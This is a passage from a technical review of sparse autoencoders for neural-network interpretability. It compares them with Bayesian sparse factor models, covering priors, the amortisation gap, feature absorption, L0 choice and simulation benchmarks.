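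ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can use more factors for one concept than for another, but they need flat boundaries. TopK allows more flexible boundaries but activates the same number of factors for every input. An SAE may therefore miss a concept that the network represents, and an SAE with a different encoder may find it.

### What separates an SAE from a Bayesian factor model

A Bayesian factor model returns a distribution over codes, whereas an SAE returns one code. The difference matters when atoms overlap. If two atoms of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99 and an activation equals the first, using the second atom instead gives a squared error of 0.02 and the same L1 norm. With noise variance 0.01, the posterior density of the code that uses the second atom is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the density of the code that uses the first. A biologist with the posterior would see that either factor could be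 responsible, while an SAE user would see only one active factor.

Researchers settle on a single code mainly to reduce computation. Olshausen and Millman explain that learning an overcomplete dictionary properly requires sampling from the posterior, which a sparse prior makes so sharply peaked that conventional sampling becomes cumbersome.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) offer a compromise. Their encoder predicts a mean and a variance for each factor, and training penalises the distance between this distribution and the prior. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) gives each factor a sparse prior, a mixture of a Gaussian with variance 1 and a narrow one with variance 0.05. Putting 80% of the weight on the narrow Gaussian made the codes much sparser, generally without harming reconstruction. But the sparse prior was not enough by itself, because the codes were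 far less sparse without an extra term that pulled their overall distribution towards it. Even with that term, the sparsity is weak, because the narrow Gaussian favours values near zero instead of exactly zero.

The prior on the loadings $W$ also differs. Genetics models commonly use a sparse prior, but an SAE with atoms of fixed length has in effect a uniform prior over directions, so its loadings are dense.

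### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation. An SAE instead trains one encoder to predict all the solutions, an approach called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes for the same dictionary.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap cannot be zero for an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity. They assume that up to $K\ge2$ of $N$ factors are active, that the activation has fewer than $N$ dimensions, and that the dictionary preserves enough information for an ideal method to recover every code. The gap remains because the encoder's values before the nonlinearity are linear functions of the activation, so they span at most as many dimensions as the activation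 has, which is too few to produce every sparse code correctly.

In Cui and colleagues' example of three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, an encoder that used the atoms as its weights lost a factor. Other weights would not solve the problem. Any activation between two neighbouring atoms has a unique non-negative code with at most two active factors, which are the factors for those two atoms. Each factor should therefore be active for every activation within 120 degrees of its atom, a wedge of 240 degrees. A ReLU factor is active on a half-plane, which cannot match that wedge.

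The theorem concerns all possible sparse codes, so an encoder could still be accurate on the codes that occur. O'Neill and colleagues explain that earlier recovery results for particular distributions do not contradict theirs. The size of the gap in practice is an empirical question.

They measured it on synthetic data with 16 factors, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. The score was the average correlation between true factors and their learned counterparts. When the true dictionary was given, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising each code separately scored highest. When the dictionary was also unknown, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than any method with a standard SAE dictionary or a learned encoder. The gap was larger in a test with 1,000 factors in 200 dimensions.

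O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from the language model GPT-2 Small. One used a standard encoder, one used an encoder with a hidden layer, and one used an iterative sparse coding method. To score a factor, they had one instance of GPT-4o explain it and another use the explanation to predict where the factor would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer.

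If closing the amortisation gap made factors more readable, sparse coding should have done better than the standard encoder. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that their sparse coding run was poorly trained, and its reconstruction error was the highest of the three. They do not explain why the hidden-layer encoder did best. A more powerful encoder might also compute properties that the network does not use, a worry that had led earlier researchers to prefer simple encoders. A readability score cannot show whether this happens. Stronger encoders may also give less consistent results between training runs, as Nelson and colleagues found with theirs.

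### Independent tokens and patches

The SAE loss also contains an assumption about how the codes of different tokens relate. For a text with $T$ tokens, the total loss is a sum over tokens, and the L1 norm is itself a sum over factors. A sum in the exponent is a product of densities, so the prior on all the codes together is

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\exp\!\Big(-b\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{k=1}^{K}e^{-b|z_{tk}|}.$$

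Under this prior, a factor that was active at the last token is no more likely to be active at the next one. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) states this as a general property of SAEs whose sparsity rules apply to each token separately. TopK makes the factors within one token depend on each other, because they compete for $k$ places, but it treats the tokens as independent. The paper adds that the number of active factors must then have the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

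Language models violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues estimated that the number of dimensions activations occupy rises steadily with position in a text. They also found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Part of that is expected by chance, since 500 unrelated vectors would explain about a quarter of the variance in a 2,000-dimensional space. But the activations were much more structured than an artificial signal that the researchers built to have the same statistics at every position.

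A mismatched prior can still give correct codes. If two neighbouring tokens have similar activations, a good encoder will give them similar codes whatever the prior assumes about their relation. The independence assumption matters mainly when different codes fit the data about equally well. Suppose an object covers four patches of an image, and two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99 describe it almost equally well. A code that uses the first atom on all four patches and a code that alternates between the atoms have the same L1 norm and nearly the same error. Only a prior that links the patches would clearly favour using the same atom on all four.

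In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition that shuffling the patches of an image together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. They show that the order carries information in DINOv2, where a patch's true neighbours explain more of its activation than an equal number of random patches from the same image. They blame the independence assumption for factors whose maps have holes inside the object they should cover. They also blame the limit on the number of active factors, because under that limit atoms that mix pieces of several concepts can reconstruct better than atoms for whole concepts.

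A fixed limit on the number of active factors can also break up smooth structures. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activations near some point vary in at least as many directions as there are active factors, an accurate SAE must use different active sets for points arbitrarily close together. They connect this with feature splitting. Dorrell derived splitting from the L1 penalty without reference to token order, so the temporal assumption is at most one of the causes of splitting.

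In 1996, Olshausen suggested that the prior could use a Markov random field, in which each variable depends directly on its neighbours, instead of treating coefficients as independent. Mencattini and colleagues use such a field to link the codes of neighbouring patches. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

### Jeffreys-type priors in neural networks

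The $1/|\beta|$ prior entered deep learning as a prior on network weights. Variational dropout, a technique from the mid-2010s, adds random noise to each weight and learns how much noise the weight can tolerate. It uses a log-uniform prior, which is flat in $\log|w|$ and therefore has density proportional to $1/|w|$, the same form as Figueiredo's. Weights that tolerate a lot of noise contribute little, so one can delete them to make the network smaller. The posterior is improper, as in regression, but pruning only requires that the smaller network predict well, which would not be enough for interpreting its parts.

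Similar priors on factors have been used since the beginning of sparse coding. Olshausen and Field's penalty $\log(1+z^2)$ corresponds to a Cauchy prior, which has heavy tails but a finite peak. *A Sparsity-promoting Dictionary Model for Variational Autoencoders* (2022) uses a sparse code in a VAE and gives each entry a Gaussian prior with its own variance, motivated by an inverse-gamma prior on that variance. The inverse-gamma prior becomes the Jeffreys prior as its two parameters go to zero.

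The most direct test of such a penalty in an SAE comes from Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*. One of their baselines replaces $|z|$ with $\log(|z|+\epsilon)$ for a small constant $\epsilon$. They introduce it as an approximation to the L0 norm, but the MAP correspondence turns it into the prior

$$p(z)\propto(|z|+\epsilon)^{-\lambda/2\sigma^2}.$$

At $\lambda=2\sigma^2$, this prior approaches the Jeffreys form as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the density finite at zero. For $\lambda>2\sigma^2$, the prior is proper and has the same form as the one Lee and colleagues proposed for regression.

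Lu and colleagues' own model, VAEase, modifies a VAE with a standard Gaussian prior. Although that prior is not sparse, the training objective can still switch factors off. For a factor with predicted mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the distance from the prior is

$$\tfrac12\left(m^2+s^2-1-\log s^2\right).$$

An unused factor can match the prior exactly, with mean 0 and variance 1, and incur no penalty. A factor that carries precise information needs a small variance $s^2$. If $s^2$ is close to the reconstruction's noise variance $\gamma$, the penalty includes the term $\tfrac12\log(1/\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ shrinks, this term outweighs the penalty on the factor's size, so the objective increasingly resembles an L0 penalty.

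In an ordinary VAE, however, an unused factor sends random noise to the decoder, which can block it only by setting that factor's weights to zero. This removes the factor for all inputs. VAEase multiplies each factor by $1-s$ before decoding, so a factor with $s=1$ on one input contributes nothing there but remains available for others. Lu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of vanishing noise, the best solutions for data on several low-dimensional surfaces use exactly as many active factors on each surface as the surface has dimensions.

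The comparison used both synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces and 512-dimensional activations from a small Pythia language model. On the synthetic data, the score for each subspace was the number of factors used anywhere within it, so a TopK SAE with $k=4$ can score above 4 if it uses different sets of factors for different points in the same subspace.

| Method | Active factors in each subspace (truth: 4, 4, 4) | Pythia: reconstruction error | Pythia: average active factors |
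|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with log penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The log penalty came closer to the truth than L1 on the synthetic data, but on Pythia it used many more factors for a slightly lower error. Optimisation may be one reason. In a simplified setting with fixed, perpendicular directions, Lu and colleagues prove that the SAE loss can have $2^d$ local minima for a single $d$-dimensional input, while the VAEase loss has only one. The Jeffreys prior multiplies modes in the same way in regression. VAEase was both sparser and more accurate on Pythia, but Lu and colleagues did not examine what its factors meant, relying instead on the premise that fewer active factors are easier to explain.

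## Tests on data whose true factors are known

A model with low reconstruction error and few active factors, like VAEase on Pythia, could still have learned the wrong factors. Nobody knows Pythia's true features, so researchers use simulations to test whether a method recovers the right ones. They choose the true factors, generate data from them, fit a model to the data alone, match the learned factors to the true ones, and count the matches.

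### Scoring a match

The order of learned atoms is arbitrary, so the score has to begin by pairing them with true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each atom $w_j$ with a different true direction $f_i$, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. With all vectors scaled to length 1 and $M$ pairs, the score is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac1M\sum_{(i,j)}|w_j^\top f_i|.$$

Suppose both atoms of a two-atom dictionary have a cosine of 0.9 with the first of two features and 0.1 with the second. Averaging each atom's cosine with its nearest feature gives a score of 0.9, although the dictionary is missing the second feature. If each atom must be matched to a different feature, the average is 0.5. By chance alone, the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.33 with any given feature.

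Reconstruction has its own score, the explained variance:

$$1-\frac{E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{E\lVert x-E[x]\rVert^2}.$$

The reconstruction score is 1 when the reconstruction $\hat x$ is perfect and 0 when the model does no better than predicting the mean. It can differ from the score for feature recovery because an inexact atom still reconstructs much of a feature. For example, an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to a feature can reconstruct 64% of that feature's squared length.

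### Sampling against variational inference

For Bayesian factor models, simulations can show how much accuracy a fast approximation loses. Foo and Shim (2021), in *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis*, generated 100 samples of 800 variables from six factors. One factor affected every variable, and the other five affected between 7.5% and 50% of them. They gave the loadings a spike-and-slab prior and fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and by variational inference. Their variational approximation modelled each loading jointly with its on-off switch, which avoids the failure that Spence analysed.

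With moderate noise, three of the five MCMC chains recovered the pattern of zeros well. The other two had not converged after 200,000 iterations, which took more than two hours per chain. All ten variational runs finished in about 10 seconds. They stopped at different local optima, but the run with the best variational objective was about as accurate as the best chain. An analyst could choose that run with real data too, because computing the objective does not require the true factors.

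Sampling had an advantage only when the noise was as strong as the signal. In that case, two of the five chains found the sparsest factor, which affected about 60 variables, while the other three chains and all ten variational runs missed it. A very sparse factor is easy to interpret once found, but it is harder to detect because few variables provide evidence of it. Foo and Shim also made the test easier by specifying in advance how many sparse and dense factors the model should have.

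### Dense factors among sparse ones

In gene data, dense factors often come from laboratory procedures. For example, if technicians process the samples in two batches, the readings of nearly all genes may shift between batches. In *A latent factor model with a mixture of sparse and dense factors*, Gao, Brown and Engelhardt (2013) simulated 200 samples of 500 genes with ten sparse factors, each affecting 10 to 20 genes. In a second simulation, they added five dense factors that affected every gene.

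A prior that makes every factor sparse can split one dense factor into many sparse ones. Suppose that a batch effect shifts all 500 genes equally and the prior in effect limits each factor to 20 genes. The model then needs 25 factors to cover the batch effect. All 25 rise and fall together across samples, although the model assumes that they are independent, and the boundaries between their gene lists are arbitrary. A biologist would mistake the batch effect for 25 groups of co-regulated genes.

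SFAmix, a model by Gao and colleagues, estimates whether each factor is sparse or dense. Each loading of a sparse factor has its own variance under a horseshoe-type prior, while the loadings of a dense factor share one variance. When dense factors were present, SFAmix recovered the sparse loadings best. The two methods that shrink all factors equally, sparse PCA and a dictionary-learning algorithm called K-SVD, did worst. Geneticists often subtract the first few principal components before looking for sparse factors, but this also did worse than SFAmix, even with the correct number of components, probably because the subtraction removes some of the sparse signal.

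Gao and colleagues had to apply a cut-off to the loadings from several of the other methods before they could compare how many were zero. In the simulation without dense factors, a true factor affected 15 genes on average. SFAmix's factors had 10 non-zero loadings and sparse PCA's had 23, but those of two other Bayesian models had 495 and 500. One of those two had almost no zeros even though it uses a spike-and-slab prior, possibly because the estimates were posterior means, which are rarely exactly zero.

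Recovering dense factors also means less than recovering sparse ones, because dense loadings have no zeros to rule out rotations. Gao and colleagues therefore compared only the covariance that the dense factors produce together. On real data from 480 cell lines, SFAmix found 399 factors, 32 of them dense, and the dense ones correlated well with some known influences, including batch effects. Some sparse factors explained more variance than some dense ones, so an analyst could not have told the two kinds apart by how much variance they explained.

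For SAEs, "dense" describes the factors instead of the loadings, and a dense factor is active on a large share of tokens. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense factors often reflect something real in the network, even though they look like failures of the sparsity penalty. They found that these factors tend to come in pairs with opposite atoms. A non-negative code needs such a pair to represent a quantity $s$ that takes both signs, since $s=\max(s,0)-\max(-s,0)$. If both signs are equally common, each factor in the pair is active on half the tokens.

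Sun and Stolfo then removed the directions of the dense factors from the activations and retrained the SAE. This suppressed new dense factors, which should have returned if they were only an artefact of training. Sun and Stolfo also identified roles for some dense factors, such as tracking a token's position or part of speech. This evidence is less direct than a simulation, but it suggests that an SAE restricted to sparse factors would misrepresent part of the network, much as sparse PCA misrepresented the batch effects.

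### Independent features and the correct sparsity

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave SAEs a test with strong superposition but no other complications. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200}b_i\,c_i\,f_i.$$

The switch $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other switches. The strength $c_i$ has a log-normal distribution with median 1. In one version of the data, every feature had $p_i=0.00625$. In the other, the logarithm of $p_i$ was uniform, with $p_i$ between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, which gives a few common features and many rare ones. Activations contained 20 features on average in both versions. Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE 3,200 factors and a target of 20 active ones, so the analyst's two main choices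 were correct.

The test covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested subsets of its factors so that each subset can reconstruct the activation alone. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. When the frequencies were unequal, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

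These percentages give a feature that occurs once in 300,000 activations the same weight as one that occurs once in 16. Under the log-uniform distribution, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK's 43% is therefore a much better result than it looks if common features matter most. The raw percentage is more relevant to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one connected with a dangerous behaviour. The calculation also shows that the three weaker architectures reached 71% partly by approximating features that had no matching atom.

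TopK's success is odd from a Bayesian point of view, because it fixes the number of active features at 20, which was wrong for most activations, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU describe the data better. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its stricter constraint, which leaves the optimiser fewer alternative solutions. If they are right, the false assumption helped through its effect on training.

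### Feature absorption

No feature in that simulation implied another, but in language this is common. For example, whenever a token is "short", it also starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that an SAE can then learn a factor that looks like "starts with S" but does not activate on "short". Instead, the factor for "short" also encodes that the token starts with S. They call this feature absorption.

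One toy model had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present 25% of the time and three present 5% of the time. When the features were independent, an SAE with an L1 penalty learned all four perfectly. In a second test, one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, still 5% of the time. The learned factor for the common feature then stopped responding whenever that rarer feature was present, and the atom for the rarer feature became a mixture of both features' directions.

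Dorrell's base64 example showed how an L1 penalty can merge a child's atom with its parent's. The frequencies in this toy model show how much that reduces the penalty. Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $b$ the direction for "short". The absorbed dictionary again replaces $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$.

| Input | Frequency | Separate factors (general, specific) | Absorbed (general, specific) |
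|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S: $a$ | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short": $a+b$ | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average L1 norm | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption reduces both the L1 norm and the number of active factors without increasing reconstruction error. Training can reach it gradually. If atoms have a fixed length of 1 and the specific atom is proportional to $b+\delta a$, the L1 norm for "short" is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for atoms whose length can grow, where the norm falls from 2 to 1.

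This effect also occurs when the implication is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general factor still responded to inputs with both, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. When feature strengths varied, the general factor also responded weakly to inputs with both features, and it did not respond when the general feature was weaker than usual.

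Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One SAE factor detected tokens that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a factor's activations that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it detects. The factor did not activate on "short", but a factor specific to that word did. The specific factor's atom had only about a fifth of the main atom's cosine with the "starts with S" direction, but the specific factor was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

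An intervention confirmed that the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" factor sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from that factor's atom, switching the factor off had no significant effect. They detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser ones. They consider their measure an underestimate because it counts only cases where one absorbing factor dominates and the general factor is completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to absorption by several factors.

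Absorption is more harmful than ordinary feature splitting. If "starts with L" splits into one factor for capital L and one for lower-case l, a reader can find both and combine them. An absorbed factor has exceptions that its strongest examples do not show. Someone who looked at those examples would label the factor "starts with S" and wrongly expect it to respond to "short".

### The wrong number of active factors

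With a real network, the analyst has to guess L0, here the average number of active factors per input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of a wrong guess on data with perpendicular features, which ruled out superposition as a cause of errors. In their smallest model, five features were each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2, and the first was positively correlated with the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the atoms for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. The added component was negative when the correlation was negative.

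Two features are enough to see why training moves away from the correct atoms. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular features of strength 1, and allow only one active factor and no biases. A share $q$ of inputs contains both features, and the rest contain one or the other equally often. With the correct atoms, the squared error is 1 whenever both features are present, so it averages $q$. If each atom tilts towards the other feature by an angle $\theta$, the average error becomes

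$$q\,(1-\sin2\theta)+(1-q)\sin^2\theta.$$

For a small tilt, the gain is about $2q\theta$ and the loss is about $(1-q)\theta^2$, so some tilt always lowers the error. With $q=0.2$, the best tilt is about 13 degrees and reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.15. Each tilted atom still has a cosine of 0.97 with its feature, so a matching score would barely change. The damage grows when an atom collects components from many correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error.

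In a model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the SAE with the incorrect dictionary would have looked better.

Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed features but left many atoms correct, whereas setting it to 5 affected every atom. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and ended at 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 never fully learned them.

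Because mixed atoms overlap more, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the L0 at which the average absolute cosine between atoms is lowest. In the simulations, that L0 matched the true value. For SAEs with 32,768 factors on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks peaked near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

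The estimate of 200 is uncertain. On Gemma the curve had a long, nearly flat stretch, and at an L0 of 750 some factors appeared too active and others not active enough. Chanin and colleagues had found Gemma's cleanest factors for detecting first letters at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. A correct L0 is also not enough to recover the features, since three of the four architectures in Korznikov and colleagues' test had one and still missed over 90% of them.

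### How closely simulated features resemble real ones

The simulations differ in how many features share the space and how those features depend on each other. The last row describes *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger simulation meant to be realistic.

| Simulation | Features / dimensions | Average number present | Frequencies | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 / 100 | 20 | Equal or log-uniform | None |
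| Chanin and colleagues | 4 / 50 | 0.4 | One common, three rare | One implication |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, wrong L0 | 50 / 100 | 11 | Falling from 34.5% to 5% | Random correlations |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | 16,384 / 768 | 34 | Falling from 40% to 0.05% | Correlations and hierarchies |

About two thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench are arranged in trees. A child feature can occur only with its parent, and siblings, like "dog" and "bird", cannot occur together. The standard SAE for this test has 4,096 factors, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer factors than there are features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached an F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096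 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features despite superposition.

In contrast, an SAE that uses matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. Matching pursuit picks active factors one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. As feature directions overlapped more, the SAE's explained variance rose while its recovery fell. This qualifies O'Neill and colleagues' finding that better inference recovers codes more accurately. SynthSAEBench has four times as many features as atoms, and a flexible encoder can use the overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error without finding the features.

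Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard such tests as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that fails when features really are linear directions is unlikely to work on a real network. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic version of their test would only be harder, but this is doubtful because their test uses very few dimensions, only 100. If an encoder uses the true atoms as its weights, the 20 features present give each absent feature a random reading with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$. About 40 absent features would then read above 1, the typical strength of a feature that is present. In SynthSAEBench the standard deviation is about 0.21 times that strength, so practically no absent feature would read so high. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions it would be 0.21 with 100 features present and 0.29 with 200, but nobody knows how many are actually present.

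Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. TopK again did best, with an average best cosine of 0.64 at 20 active factors, while Matryoshka came last with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first, though they did not include TopK. The two groups used different training settings and matching scores, so a ranking of architectures from one simulation may differ in another, even on the same data.

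Both sets of simulations place feature directions at random, whereas a network may give related features related directions. They also assume that every feature is a single direction, which excludes structures such as the circle for days of the week. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows what number of features, correlations or overlap would be realistic. They point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in real SAEs, including that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but learn good features. This is some evidence that the benchmark is realistic, but quite different sets of features could produce the same patterns.

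Simulated data can also help researchers check the benchmarks they use on real networks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and adds an oracle with the true directions and activations, as well as damaged SAEs with random weights or shuffled atoms. A reliable benchmark should rank the oracle above the damaged SAEs.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights scored close to fully trained ones on standard measures. They concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simple simulation. But they also argue that these measures cannot be used to tell whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. If so, the measures cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

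## Experiments that change the prior

Even when the true factors are unknown, researchers can fit models with different priors to the same data and compare the results. The comparison shows the effect of the prior only if little else changes. In practice, the inference method, the encoder or the number of active factors usually changes too, and any of these could explain part of the difference.

### L1, Laplace and spike-and-slab on the same data

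Mohamed and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining sparse factors in the same linear factor model. The L1 version finds the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior by alternately optimizing the factors and the loadings. The Bayesian Laplace version uses the same prior but averages over posterior samples drawn by MCMC. The spike-and-slab version also averages over samples, but its prior gives each factor a binary variable that can set it to exactly zero.

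The L1 and Bayesian Laplace models use the same prior but different inference. The spike-and-slab model keeps the averaging of the Bayesian Laplace model but changes the prior, so comparing it directly with L1 mixes the effects of prior and inference. The Bayesian models also learn their parameters from the data, whereas the L1 penalties are chosen by cross-validation on 5% of the entries.

The data came from five sources. For binary data and counts, the researchers replaced the Gaussian noise distribution with one suited to the data, such as a Poisson for word counts.

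| Data | Observations × variables | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial images made of four kinds of block | 100 × 36 | Binary |
| Patches of natural photographs | 10,000 × 144 | Real numbers |
| Attributes of animal species | 33 × 102 | Binary |
| Newsgroup documents | 100 × 200 | Word counts |
| Human genetic variants (HapMap) | 100 × 200 | Binary |

Mohamed and colleagues hid a random 10% of the entries in each dataset, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden entries. They repeated this with 20 random selections. They scored the predictions by root mean squared error and by the number of bits needed to encode the hidden entries. With random guessing, encoding the hidden entries of the block images would take 360 bits.

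Spike-and-slab predicted best overall, and its advantage grew with the number of factors. On the photographs, the three methods performed similarly when there were fewer factors than pixels. In the overcomplete case, with 192 factors for 144 pixels, spike-and-slab did much better than the Bayesian Laplace model, which in turn did better than L1, so both the averaging and the change of prior seem to have helped. The genetic data showed a similar trend: spike-and-slab and L1 had similar squared errors with few factors and very different ones with many.

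In the newsgroup data, about 93% of the word counts are zero, and 1,436 are not. The L1 model's reconstructions had too few non-zero counts, while the spike-and-slab model handled the sparse data well. The spike-and-slab model still predicted better when Mohamed and colleagues stopped its sampler after the time that L1 had needed, including L1's search for good penalties.

They attribute L1's poor results to shrinkage from soft thresholding, since a rate $b$ large enough to suppress irrelevant factors also shrinks the relevant ones. A spike-and-slab prior largely avoids this because it has separate parameters for how many factors are active and how large they are.

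This may also explain why the gap widens with more factors. Suppose that each unused factor receives an independent noise reading with variance 1, and that noise should switch on only one of them per observation on average. With 20 unused factors, the soft threshold $b$ must be about 1.96. With 190, it must be about 2.79, and soft thresholding also shrinks every factor that is present by that amount. In practice the readings are not independent, because the factors of an overcomplete model overlap, but more unused factors still require a stronger penalty.

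Better prediction does not imply more readable factors, because the rotation problem means that a model could predict the hidden entries perfectly even if its factors were thoroughly mixed. Mohamed and colleagues did not report whether people could interpret the factors or whether the model had recovered the four kinds of block in the artificial images.

### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

SAEs with an L1 penalty shrink their factors in the same way. In the earlier example with three perpendicular atoms and $\lambda=2$, each factor was 1 too small, which added 3 to the squared error. Lowering $\lambda$ would reduce this error but activate more factors. Multiplying a factor by a constant cannot correct the shrinkage, because a value of 2 would need to grow by 50% and a value of 9 by only 11%.

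Three designs avoid the problem by separating the decision to activate a factor from the estimate of its size. A gated SAE computes these separately and applies the L1 penalty only to the activation decision. TopK and JumpReLU restrict how many factors are active but not how large they are. Shi and colleagues point out that if the two computations of a gated encoder share their weights, it becomes a JumpReLU encoder with a rescaling for each factor. All three designs move from a Laplace-type prior towards a spike with a flat slab, much as Mohamed and colleagues did, but the designs still return a single code instead of averaging over the posterior.

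It is hard to say how much each design helps. According to Shi and colleagues, gated SAEs improved sparsity roughly twofold over an L1 baseline in their original tests. But the tests of gated and TopK SAEs differed in width, in how they measured quality and in how they treated factors that never activate, and they found different rates of such factors. A fair comparison has to match these conditions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives every design the same activations, width and training budget, and tunes the L1 and gated penalties towards 64 active factors.

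In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) compared three SAE designs, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, on the 512-dimensional activations of a one-layer language model. Each SAE had 2,048 factors and a target of 256 active factors, and they trained each design with 13 random seeds. TopK explained 90.0% of the variance, JumpReLU 92.1% and BatchTopK 95.1%, with almost no variation between seeds. JumpReLU had slightly more active factors than the others, about 270. Fixing the number of active factors for every token, as TopK does, cut the variance explained by about five percentage points compared with BatchTopK.

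Their test has no L1 baseline, but a test by Lubana and colleagues does. On web text, their ReLU SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B had a normalised error of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for both TopK and BatchTopK. Shrinkage would produce such a gap, but so could a difference in the number of active factors.

The choice among the newer designs often matters less. On SynthSAEBench's simulated data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 at 20 and 25 active factors and were close in feature matching and reconstruction. *WriteSAE* (2026) decomposes the memory of a recurrent layer in a small Qwen model. With BatchTopK, the factors fell into two groups, and the median cosine between an atom and what the model itself writes to memory was 29 times as high in one group as in the other. Retraining with JumpReLU gave the same two groups and a ratio of 105,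 although about 1,142 factors were active instead of 32. The gated version failed to train properly. In one variant, every factor switched off during the first pass through the data, and in another, the error was seven times as high at equal sparsity.

### Variational sparse autoencoders

Mohamed and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs might also benefit from representing uncertainty. A variational SAE is designed to do this, using the probabilistic encoder and training penalty of a VAE.

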